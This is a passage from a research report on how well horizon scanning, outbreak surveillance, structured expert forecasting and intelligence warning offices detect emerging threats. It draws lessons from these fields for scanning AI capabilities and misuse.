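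Even that would not catch an issue that nobody submitted, as happened with biofuels. Only an independent list of the decade's important developments would reveal that kind of miss. The 2014 paper suggests judging scans by whether they reduce the proportion of emerging issues that go unidentified, but the ten-year review followed only the 15 topics the panel had published.

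## Does continuous monitoring find disease outbreaks sooner?

Disease surveillance, unlike the conservation scans, has an independent list of dated events. Governments report confirmed outbreaks whether or not a scanner has flagged them, so an evaluator can compare the date of each official report with the date a monitoring system first mentioned the outbreak. The monitoring system is usually earlier, typically by one to ten days. But for COVID-19, the case with the fullest record, doctors noticed the outbreak first and the monitoring systems passed on what they had found.

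### Searching the news for illness

Health ministries have traditionally counted the cases that clinics and laboratories report. These counts are fairly reliable but slow, and they mostly cover diseases that someone has already decided to track. Event-based surveillance means searching news, social media, rumours and clinicians' messages for unusual illness of any kind.

ProMED, which began in 1994, relies on volunteer experts in 32 countries, who read reports of unusual illness, add comments and email them to nearly 80,000 subscribers. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, relies mostly on software that sorts news and maps it. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) uses both people and software, and the World Health Organization (WHO) pools many such sources in a system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources.

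*Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021) describes a day's work at GPHIN. Software collects about 7,000 articles, removes duplicates, translates the rest and scores them for relevance, which eliminates about half. Analysts, who together work in nine languages, go through the remaining 3,500. They put 1,000 to 1,500 in a searchable database and normally choose five to ten for a Daily Report to Canadian officials. If something looks urgent, they can also email subscribers around the world an Alert with a link to a single article.

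Until 2007 the WHO could act only on what governments told it. The revised International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, made early rumours much more useful by letting the WHO ask a government to verify an unofficial report.

### How many days it gains

*Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) covers 111 outbreaks from the second half of 2012. The first official report of an outbreak came a median of 1.26 days after the first unofficial one.

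A more detailed test showed a larger gain. Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, took 29 outbreaks and human cases of H5N1 bird flu that the WHO or the World Organisation for Animal Health had reported around March 2010, and searched seven monitoring systems for earlier mentions. Individual systems had found between 38% and 72% of the events before the official report, and the seven together had found 93%. The pooled systems were 10.2 days ahead on average, with a longer lead for animal outbreaks (13.5 days) than for human cases (6.9 days).

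These searchers knew what they were looking for. Barboza and colleagues also checked what a user would have seen that March by going through every signal from the six systems that could supply the data.

| System | Signals in the month | Events found before the official report, of 29 | Signals per event found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED (human moderators) | 37 | 9 | 4 |
| Puls (automated) | 80 | 11 | 7 |
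| BioCaster (automated) | 95 | 11 | 9 |
| Argus (human moderators) | 103 | 9 | 11 |
| HealthMap (partly moderated) | 126 | 11 | 11 |
| MedISys (automated) | 347 | 11 | 32 |
| All six together | 788 | 21 | 38 |

Each system found about a third of the events, but the amount of reading required varied almost tenfold. Pooling the systems roughly doubled the share of events found, to 72%, because they found different events. Only 3% of the pooled signals were useful. The rest included duplicates and true reports that came too late, so they were not all false alarms. The study gives no figure for specificity because nobody can count the non-events that a system correctly ignored.

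The ten days probably overstate the systems' lead. They are measured from the date when an international body published the event on its website, and local vets or doctors may have known for a week by then. Much of what a monitoring system picks up is a local newspaper quoting a local official. Bird flu was also a familiar disease with its own search terms, so this was closer to watching a listed issue than to exploring for new ones. Several of the people who evaluated these systems also ran them.

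*Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) reported much worse results after testing HealthMap and the WHO's system on seasonal flu in 24 countries. The two systems detected 175 of 238 outbreaks (73.5%) at some point, but only 22 (9.2%) within two weeks of the start. The share of outbreaks indicated by HealthMap's data that were real ranged from 9% in the worst country to 100% in some others.

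This test was hard and perhaps unfair. Ganser and colleagues looked for jumps in the number of flu reports without reading them, whereas a ProMED moderator can act on a single odd message. Newspapers also have little reason to report that flu has returned. The result still shows the danger of relying on volume, a problem the European scanning project had also found with its text-mining software.

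### Why the evaluations are weak

*Systematic review* (Bravata, McDonald and colleagues, 2004) examined 115 surveillance systems that might detect an outbreak from bioterrorism. Evaluators had measured both sensitivity and specificity for only three, and the reviewers concluded that the evidence could not show how timely or accurate such systems were.

Things have improved only somewhat since then. Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System*, report that in past comparisons, alerts came between one day after official notification and 20 days before it. They point out that a slow official report makes any system look fast, and that a very early alert may concern a different illness. Several studies measured instead from the first case that investigators later identified, and found that alerts came between 19 days and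 three months after it. An alert can therefore precede official notification and still come weeks after the first case.

Shen and colleagues propose a better measure, the time between a pathogen's arrival in a country, estimated from genetic samples, and the first detectable rise in official case counts. An alert adds something only if it comes within that interval. For the Omicron variant of COVID-19, the median interval was 28 days across 117 countries, leaving time for early warning. As far as their account shows, no one has yet published how monitoring systems score on this measure, and governments keep building new systems. Europe's next, a multilingual platform called Epi+, is due in 2027, according to ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026).

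### Who noticed COVID-19 first?

Most of the dates below come from *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up to review the world's response. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* gives the dates of the first case and the lung scans, and *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* gives the date when health departments heard. The times for HealthMap and ProMED come from AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?*, and the time for GPHIN comes from its review. All times are in Wuhan time, which is 13 hours ahead of Boston, New York and Ottawa.

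| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2019 | The first confirmed patient falls ill, by the official account |
| 24 December | Doctors send a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who is not responding to treatment |
| 26–27 December | Zhang Jixian, a hospital doctor, sees abnormal lung scans in a couple and their son. The hospital reports four cases to the local disease control centre |
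| 29 December | A hospital's report reaches the city and provincial health departments |
| 30 December | The city's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, which leak online. Li Wenliang, a doctor at another hospital, warns former classmates |
| 31 December, about 8 am | Marjorie Pollack of ProMED, in New York, is working on an alert |
| 31 December, 11.30 am | A GPHIN analyst in Canada finds news of the outbreak |
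| 31 December, 12.12 pm | HealthMap sends an automated alert |
| 31 December, about 1 pm | ProMED publishes a detailed post |
| 31 December, afternoon | The health commission publicly announces 27 cases |
| 5 January 2020 | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |

HealthMap sent the first public alert outside China, but doctors had noticed the disease at least five days earlier. Everything the monitoring systems found on 31 December can be traced to the leaked notices, which were written because hospital staff had reported their patients. ProMED's alert began when a contact emailed Pollack a link to a Chinese forum post about one of the notices.

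The systems gained a few hours at most over the official announcement. Valentin, Mercier and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*, credit ProMED with a lead of one day over official notification. That day probably comes from the time difference, since ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) is dated 30 December, when it was already 31 December in Wuhan. The post already included an official count of 27 cases.

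The WHO heard about the outbreak by three routes that day. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed after seeing media reports, the WHO's own system picked up the ProMED post, and the WHO's office in China read the city's public announcement. The WHO would therefore have known by the evening without any monitoring system. But the city may have made its announcement because the notices were already spreading abroad. John Brownstein, who runs HealthMap, told AP that such monitoring tools force people to be more open.

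Faster software would not have helped much either. After the outbreak, GPHIN's analysts searched the data they had collected over the previous months and found nothing that could have led to an earlier signal. The longest delay was the 18 days between the first patient's illness and Zhang's scans, before anyone had written anything down. *Implementation of early warning, alert and response*, a study of a 2023 Marburg virus outbreak in Tanzania, uses a target of seven days for detection and one more for notification. By that standard, detection was 11 days late, but the hospital was prompt once Zhang had seen the scans. WHO (2026) wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect new threats within 24 hours of their appearance. Meeting that goal will depend far more on hospitals and laboratories than on reading the news.

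The systems also differed in how well they judged the signal. HealthMap's software rated its seriousness three out of five, and its researchers took days to recognise its importance. The ProMED moderator had handled reports on the deadly 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. She wrote that the online chatter was much like the early SARS rumours and asked whether anyone had tested for flu, SARS or legionnaires' disease. ProMED was about 30 to 45 minutes slower than HealthMap but much more useful. Although ProMED is a scanning system, its advantage that night came from one expert's memory of SARS and another's contacts.

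### The alerts that Canada stopped sending

Canada's health minister commissioned an independent review of GPHIN in November 2020. In its *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021), the panel of Bloodworth, Breton and Gully said it had seen no evidence that GPHIN could have found the outbreak sooner. A GPHIN analyst found the news at 10.30 pm in Ottawa, and it went into the next morning's Daily Report. A special report followed on 1 January, and the heads of the public health agency acted on it that day. Canada's chief medical officers heard about the outbreak on 2 January.

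But GPHIN never issued an Alert about COVID-19. It sent 887 Alerts in 2009, the year of the H1N1 flu pandemic, and 198 in 2013. In most other years of the decade it sent between 21 and 90. In 2019 it sent one, in May, and in 2020 it sent two, in August and November. Foreign subscribers received Alerts but not the Daily Report, so they got no early signal directly from GPHIN.

The panel concluded that someone had ordered a pause in the Alerts, but it found no document showing who gave the order or why. Some senior managers worried that other countries would take an Alert for the Canadian government's official position. Some of the people directly overseeing GPHIN could not say what the Alerts were for or who received them. There were also a few complaints that past Alerts had been premature or unnecessary. GPHIN's written rules for issuing Alerts date only from autumn 2020.

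Sensitivity does not measure any of this. An evaluator who searched GPHIN's database would count COVID-19 as a success, although more than half of the people on the Alert list were abroad and received nothing. Bloodworth and colleagues also found that GPHIN was poorly connected to the staff who assess risk. The signal was prompt, but Canada's Auditor General reported that the agency's first risk assessments had not considered the possibility of a pandemic.

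### What carries over to AI

Outbreak monitoring works as well as it does partly because of arrangements that AI mostly lacks, such as a case definition. The Wuhan notices described a case by four signs: fever, particular lung images, a low or normal white cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. A doctor elsewhere could check a patient against that list. AI has no agreed definition of a dangerous capability or a sudden jump in ability, so two horizon scanners can disagree about whether anything has happened, and an evaluator has no event from which to measure how long detection took.

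Laboratories then settle the question. Chinese scientists had almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January and a test for it by 10 January. AI models can be tested too, but the result can depend on how well the tester draws out a model's abilities, and outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself.

The International Health Regulations also legally require countries to assess an urgent event within 48 hours and to tell the WHO within another 24 if it may be an international emergency. Some AI developers now have to report serious incidents, but a new capability is not an incident. The countries' duty to report did not give the WHO its first news of COVID-19, which is a reason not to expect too much of a similar rule for AI. The duty was more useful after the WHO had heard of the outbreak. The WHO formally requested verification on 3 January, and Chinese officials briefed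 it on 44 cases the same day. Someone who hears a rumour about an unreleased AI model usually has no such right to an answer.

The biggest difference may be that outbreaks are hard to hide, because sick people go to hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to diagnose them. AI misuse is somewhat similar, since its victims may complain to a bank or the police. But a new capability inside an AI company has no victims to report it. Lead times from disease surveillance are therefore a reasonable guide to how much earlier scanning might detect AI misuse, but they are probably too optimistic for AI capabilities.

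Some of these methods would transfer easily to AI. Pooling several scanners with different sources should raise sensitivity, as it did for bird flu, if someone has time to read the extra reports. An AI scanning team could also search its old files for missed signs after every surprise, as GPHIN's analysts did after COVID-19. The search would show whether the team had the sign but misjudged it or failed to pass it on, or whether it needs different sources.

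## Does adding structure improve expert judgment?

Besides a procedure, a scan usually has a budget, a deadline and more people than ordinary expert attention does. Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of procedure by testing several ways of structuring judgment. Training, teamwork and averaging make forecasts more accurate, while one technique that intelligence agencies teach widely seems to add little or nothing. But nearly all these experiments give participants a question to answer, whereas a scan has to come up with its own.

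### Why experts might miss a change

At the end of 2007, the managers of a British bank's mortgage division were seriously considering a mortgage that parents could hand down to their children. House prices had risen for 15 years, and the managers assumed they would keep rising. Prices fell sharply the next year. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, use the case to show how people anchor on the present. They also warn that recent experience influences which trends people think of.

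Specialisation can have a similar effect. A mortgage lender in 2007 would have watched British incomes and interest rates closely, but perhaps not the American bond market, where the trouble began. Consulting more specialists helps less than it seems to if they all read the same journals and go to the same conferences, because they tend to miss the same things.

Meetings may not help either. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, list several ways groups go wrong. People may defer to whoever spoke first, each treating earlier opinions as evidence, until the group adopts one person's guess. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so a fact that only one member knows may never come up.

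### How well experts forecast unaided

Between the mid-1980s and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well experts forecast without any special procedure. He asked 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events, and collected more than 80,000 forecasts. A typical question had three possible answers: something would stay about the same, increase, or decrease.

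In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported that experts as a group were roughly as accurate as someone who gave each of the three possible answers the same probability. Simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past were more accurate than the experts. Experts were little better within their own specialty than well-informed people from outside it. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

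The unaided experts' more common mistake was to predict changes that did not come. If they had simply expected things to go on as before, they would have matched the rules that beat them, so this result doesn't show that experts anchor too much on the present. A horizon scanner, whose job is to look for change, could easily make the same mistake.

### The Delphi method against ordinary discussion

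The Delphi method addresses deference by having experts score anonymously in rounds. In a 1999 review of experiments on the method, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. The panels were also more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 comparisons and less accurate in two, with two ties.

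Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, on which panel members had little expertise to share. A later experiment was less favourable to Delphi. In 2011, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong had 227 participants estimate ten factual percentages by different methods, and found no significant overall difference between Delphi and face-to-face meetings. Delphi did better on two questions and about equally well on the rest. Delphi probably gives a modest advantage over a meeting and takes little effort, which is a reasonable case for the private scoring in Sutherland's panel procedure.

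### What won the forecasting tournaments

The best evidence comes from a series of forecasting contests between 2011 and 2015, sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. University teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments as part of its entry.

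In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different kinds of training and ways of working. Some took a 45-minute course on probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25. In the second year, the researchers put 60 of the best performers, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them "superforecasters".

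They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not, and one who says 50% scores 0.5 either way. These are the average scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

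| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Midway through the period when a question was open, training alone cut the error by about 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The volunteers chose which questions to answer, which could distort these averages, but both effects held when the researchers compared scores within each question. The training effect also lasted. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each of the four years.

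Teamwork had the larger effect, but team members were also taught to criticise one another's reasoning constructively, so the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of teamwork. Volunteers who could see other people's forecasts did better than those who could not, and teams did better still. The volunteers who saw forecasts but were not in teams resembled a Delphi panel without the repeated rounds. They saw numbers but no arguments, so the extra gain in teams may have come from sharing articles and reasons. A scan in which participants share only scores would miss that gain.

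The superforecasters' error was about a third lower than that of the trained ordinary teams. Part of this was skill. If luck had put them in the top 2%, they should have slipped back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that they did not in either of two years. But no comparable group of top performers stayed outside the elite teams, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from picking good people and how much from putting them together. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, which means they kept checking for news and revising.

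The scores in the table are for individuals, so they exclude the further gain from statistical aggregation. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, list aggregation as one of four reasons the project beat the simple average of the crowd. The best formula gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and pushed the average away from 50%. The last step makes sense when people have different evidence. If five people each say 70% for five separate reasons, the reasons together justify more than 70%.

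Structure helped least early in a question, when evidence was scarcest, which is less encouraging for early warning. Compared with untrained people working alone, trained teams had 38% less error in the last week of a question but only 13% less in the first week. The first year shows the same pattern, with 39% and 20%. The superforecasters are a partial exception, because their first-week score (0.25) was about as good as the untrained individuals' last-week score (0.26). On questions that stayed open for a month or more, that is a lead of at least three weeks.

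One question shows how good forecasting habits can backfire when something surprising happens. In September 2011, the organisers asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such clashes, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question (equivalent to a forecast of roughly 15%), slightly worse than the 1.31 (roughly 19%) of untrained people working alone.

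One event does not prove that 15% was too low, since something with that probability should happen about one time in seven. But people who learn to start from past frequencies will usually give low probabilities to rare events. This improves their average score but makes them look worse when the rare events that scans are meant to catch do happen.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies mostly rely on a different kind of structure. A 2004 American law, passed after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques". One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for the explanation one already prefers.

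The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 to +2. Only the negative ratings count, so the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) can go wrong. Suppose one explanation strongly fits four pieces of evidence out of five (+2 each) and strongly conflicts with the fifth (−2). A second explanation is unrelated to three of the pieces, slightly fits the fourth (+1) and slightly conflicts with the fifth (−1). ACH counts only the conflicting evidence, so it ranks the second explanation higher, at −1 against −2, despite the eight points in favour of the first.

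Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took a course in ACH and then used it. The others worked however they liked and took the course afterwards. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the 12 characteristics are independent of one another, the correct probabilities for the four tribes are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

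The ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 33 points. The ACH group was much better at telling which facts were informative, but this did not make its conclusions more accurate.

Simple statistical methods helped much more. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the answers of all 50 analysts then reduced it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging just three analysts' answers provided most of the benefit of averaging.

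The 61% is less impressive because the analysts did so badly at the start. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have been wrong by 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst even after the first correction. Someone who copied the tribes' population shares from the instructions would have been wrong by 9.5 points, about the same as the average of 50 trained people. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random answers reduced error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, unlike averaging random answers, so the analysts did have some knowledge that averaging brought out.

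Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined what the same 50 people wrote while they worked. Only 3 of the 25 in the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. ACH has no step for such information and may have distracted people from it. But the grid did make people more thorough, since 23 of the ACH group considered all 12 facts, compared with 17 of the others. About a third of each group picked the most likely tribe.

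The participants' written work also makes the experiment a weaker test of ACH. Only five people in the ACH group followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation, and 16 people in the other group drew a grid on their own, so the experiment may have compared two groups doing similar things. But the ACH group had just taken the course, and agency staff are unlikely to follow the method more faithfully on a busy day.

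Other experiments have also found limited benefit from ACH. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner and Adelman (2004) used a more complicated case because they thought the usual laboratory tasks did not resemble real analysis. Dhami and colleagues report that ACH reduced bias in that study among participants without experience of analysis, but not among those with experience, who had shown less bias to begin with. The study had only 24 participants. In a later experiment based on the real intelligence about Iraq's weapons, the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches did not significantly reduce bias. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) found no significant effect among 159 people who assessed a witness's credibility in a child abuse case. The comparison group used a looser method that also considers alternative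 explanations, so the experiment mainly shows that the ACH grid adds little to that method.

Supporters of such techniques can reply that real intelligence work is vaguer than any laboratory task, with unreliable sources and no list of possible answers. Mandel and colleagues expected this reply, and see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one. That is a good answer about weighing evidence. But the first step of ACH is to think of all the possible explanations, and the tribal task supplied them, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of one they would otherwise have missed. The agencies could settle that question themselves. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) reported that American agencies did not systematically evaluate these methods,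 and suggested controlled experiments under realistic conditions.

### Answering a question and finding one

Whoever wrote the question about the South and East China Seas had already done a scanner's work by noticing that the area was dangerous, deciding what kind of event would matter and setting a date. The forecasters only had to estimate the probability. Similarly, the analysts received a list of tribes, and the Danish oncologists a list of drugs. Nobody in 2005 was asking conservationists for the probability that biofuels would threaten wildlife, and a team of superforecasters would not have helped unless someone had thought to ask the question.

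These experiments are therefore good evidence about the later steps of a scan, when participants already have a list to score and discuss. They support scoring privately, exchanging reasons and revising often, and they suggest keeping a record of who has been right. They provide much less evidence about the first step, when each participant decides what to submit.

Averaging the panel's judgments cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that most of the panel shares. It may therefore not help even when the panel first narrows its list, because the panel can easily drop a development that only a few members understand.

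None of the experiments described here asked people to find developments that nobody had listed and then checked which of them proved important. A few come closer by counting the possibilities people produced. Dhami and colleagues cite two small studies of 27 junior engineers, in which those who used ACH did not consistently think of more explanations than those who used other techniques. Research on brainstorming gives a clearer result. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that people who worked alone and then pooled their ideas produced more than the same number of people talking together. This supports asking scanners for private submissions before they meet. But more ideas are not necessarily better ones, and brainstorming studies commonly use tasks such as thinking of uses for a familiar object, which is very different from noticing an obscure technical result.

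Research on horizon scanning does not fill the gap. Rowe and colleagues searched 20 years of academic journals for work that combined scanning with scenario planning, in which a group writes several stories about how the future could unfold. They found 22 studies, of which they classed ten as case studies, six as literature reviews, and none as experiments. Only six of the 22 gave any detail on how to identify a weak signal. The 22 include Ilmola and Kuusi's comparison of groups at an energy company, but Rowe and colleagues point out that it concerns what happens to signals people have already found.

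Rowe and colleagues' main criticism is that scanning can detect only futures that have already left some trace. A scanner who follows current trends will be looking in the wrong place when those trends break. Scenario planning avoids this by letting people imagine events for which there is no evidence yet, but managers may then watch only for the events in their own scenarios. Rowe and colleagues argue that the usual way of combining the two leaves the search either unfocused or too narrow.

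The paper goes too far when it claims that horizon scanning by itself has no method for identifying important weak signals. The conservation scans, which are not among its 22 studies, use such a method, though nobody has shown that it works well. But the paper's point about traces is sound, and careful scoring cannot solve that problem.

Their remedy is to work backwards. An organisation lists its main objectives, imagines an extreme success and an extreme failure for each, and asks what could cause them. It then watches for the earliest causes in each chain. They also suggest asking informed outsiders to rate the same causes. If the outsiders rate a cause as much more important and uncertain than the insiders do, the organisation may have a blind spot.

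This method produces questions rather than answers, as scanning requires, but Rowe and colleagues illustrate it without testing it. They believe it would have led the mortgage managers to watch for borrowers who couldn't pay, but hindsight makes that easy to believe ten years after the crash. In their other main example, from 2017, staff at a British university imagined that deadlock over Brexit would bring down the government, and that Labour would win the election and abolish tuition fees without fully replacing the money. The university had picked a sensible sign to watch for, and it appeared. The deadlock led to an early election in 2019, but the Conservatives won it and the fees stayed.

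## Do dedicated warning offices do better than ordinary analysts?

Intelligence agencies have to notice dangers that nobody has asked about, a problem the forecasting experiments left out. For more than 75 years they have argued over whether to give that job to a special office or to expect it of every analyst. Special offices have probably widened the search, and in at least one important case a warning officer was right when most specialists were wrong. But major events have surprised agencies under every arrangement, and no one seems to have published a count of hits and false alarms for any arrangement.

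The argument is mostly about strategic warning, intelligence that alerts senior decision-makers to a major threat early enough for them to choose a response. Tactical warning concerns an attack at a particular place and time.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Much of the argument goes back to Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter reviewed what American officials had known beforehand. They had been reading messages in Japan's main diplomatic code for over a year. In September 1941 the Japanese government asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each part of the harbour, and American officials had a translation of the request by 9 October.

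Wohlstetter called evidence that pointed to the coming event "signals" and irrelevant or misleading evidence "noise". The Honolulu message was a signal, but Tokyo was also asking about other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to South-East Asia. The war warning that Washington sent on 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii. Wohlstetter concluded that officials had failed because they had too much irrelevant material, and that no person or agency had all the signals at once.

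An office that gathers everything in one place would also receive all the noise, so it would still need people who could tell signals from noise.

### A special office or everyone's job?

In *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), Gentry and Gordon, who have both worked in American intelligence and taught warning analysis, argue for a special warning office. Manosevitz explains in *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?* that they want a small unit of senior analysts that can skip the usual step of clearing a draft with other offices.

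One argument for dedicated warning offices is that ordinary analysts spend most of their time on current events. Gilmour, in *Does Canada Have Anything in the Way of a Strategic Warning Intelligence Culture* (2021), recalls from his years in Canadian national security that the centre of government asked what was happening or had just happened, and hardly ever what could happen. Ordinary analysts also have to warn against their own published views. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged an attack unlikely because they assumed that Iraq needed years to recover from its war with Iran. According to Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, so many of them shared this assumption that they rarely examined it. Greg Treverton, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, also argues in his endorsement of Gentry and Gordon's book that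 when warning is every analyst's job, no one in particular is responsible for a miss.

The CIA's analytic directorate took the opposite view: its doctrine was that every analyst is a warning analyst, and that sound analysis is the best way to ensure good warning. The strongest argument for this is that only someone who knows what is normal can recognise what is odd. A specialist on the Iraqi army knows how many tanks usually move in July, while a generalist in a warning office may not. Davis (2003), who had worked with the CIA since 1956, adds that specialists have the databases and the contacts with policy-makers. They can also watch far more of the world than a staff of ten.

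A dedicated warning office may even weaken warning elsewhere. In 1992 the DCI Task Force reported to the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community. Its report, *Improving Intelligence Warning*, found that the national warning officer had become a substitute for a government-wide effort instead of its centre. An office that has to warn regularly will also find something to warn about. Davis mentions a senior policy-maker who was indignant about warnings that seemed to be issued to meet weekly deadlines and quotas.

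Manosevitz objects that Gentry and Gordon do not address the risks of a small unit, such as groupthink, confirmation bias and selective use of evidence. These risks are serious if the unit can bypass clearance, because clearance gives outsiders a chance to point out evidence the unit has ignored. But the Kuwait assumption shows that large departments have the same faults, and that clearance did not correct them.

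The DCI Task Force looked for differences in method between warning analysts and other analysts and found none, since both used the same kinds of data and reasoning. Warning analysts were more likely to identify threats because they were looking for them. That is a good reason to employ some, but they may only be raising the alarm on weaker evidence. If so, a warning office has higher sensitivity and lower specificity than ordinary analysts, like a health scanner who flags more drugs. To show better judgment, the office would have to catch more real threats without raising more false alarms.

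In practice, the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Davis accepts the CIA's doctrine only if it is judged by what analysts intend rather than what they achieve. He would leave most warning work in the regular departments but add a national officer who can publish independently. According to a review in Air University Press' *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, Gentry and Gordon also favour a hybrid. The two sides still disagree about how much of the work a special office should do and whether it may issue a warning that the specialists reject.

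### Indicator lists

Warning offices have relied heavily on lists of indicators. Cynthia Grabo wrote the standard textbook on them. She spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Defense Department, according to *Warning Intelligence*.

To build a list, analysts work out what an army must do before it can attack, such as calling up reservists, cancelling leave, moving fuel and ammunition forward and setting up field hospitals. Grabo's textbook draws the items from three sources: logic and military history in general, the particular country's doctrine, and that country's behaviour in its latest war or crisis. Analysts then check each item regularly. They may colour-code it from normal to alarming, and give some items more weight than others.

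Simply counting the items present would be misleading, because some of them also occur in peacetime. What matters is how much more likely an item is before an attack than at other times. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an army will attack this month. Commanders cancel leave before 90% of attacks but also in 30% of months without one, so cancelled leave is three times as likely before an attack. They move blood supplies forward before 80% of attacks and in only 4% of other months, so that is 20 times as likely. The calculation multiplies the odds:

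1 to 99 × 3 × 20 = 60 to 99, or a probability of about 38%

Cancelled leave alone would raise the probability to only 3%, and blood supplies alone to 17%. The combined estimate of 38% assumes the two signs are independent, so it is too high if a large exercise would lead commanders to do both.

Lists like this work well for watching armies because an army's preparations are large, physical and hard to hide, and because armies tend to repeat what they have done before. A missing item is also informative, since tanks without fuel cannot travel far.

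A new technology has no doctrine or previous war to learn from. Gilmour considers cyber attacks the hardest case because they need little preparation and give no sign beforehand. Gentry and Gordon also think cyber threats are poorly suited to indicator lists, and Manosevitz replies that this is a reason to develop other methods.

Missile programmes show how a list of warning signs can mislead analysts even when there is something to see. Davis reports that the Rumsfeld Commission, which reviewed the missile threat to the United States in 1998, complained that analysts were judging other countries' programmes too much by the Soviet model, in which elaborate tests came before deployment. A country that bought or stole its technology could skip those tests, and analysts waiting for them would see nothing. AI developers also have to buy chips and electricity in advance, and outsiders can sometimes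 see them do it. But these purchases show only that a larger model may be coming, not what it will be able to do.

### Did reorganising help?

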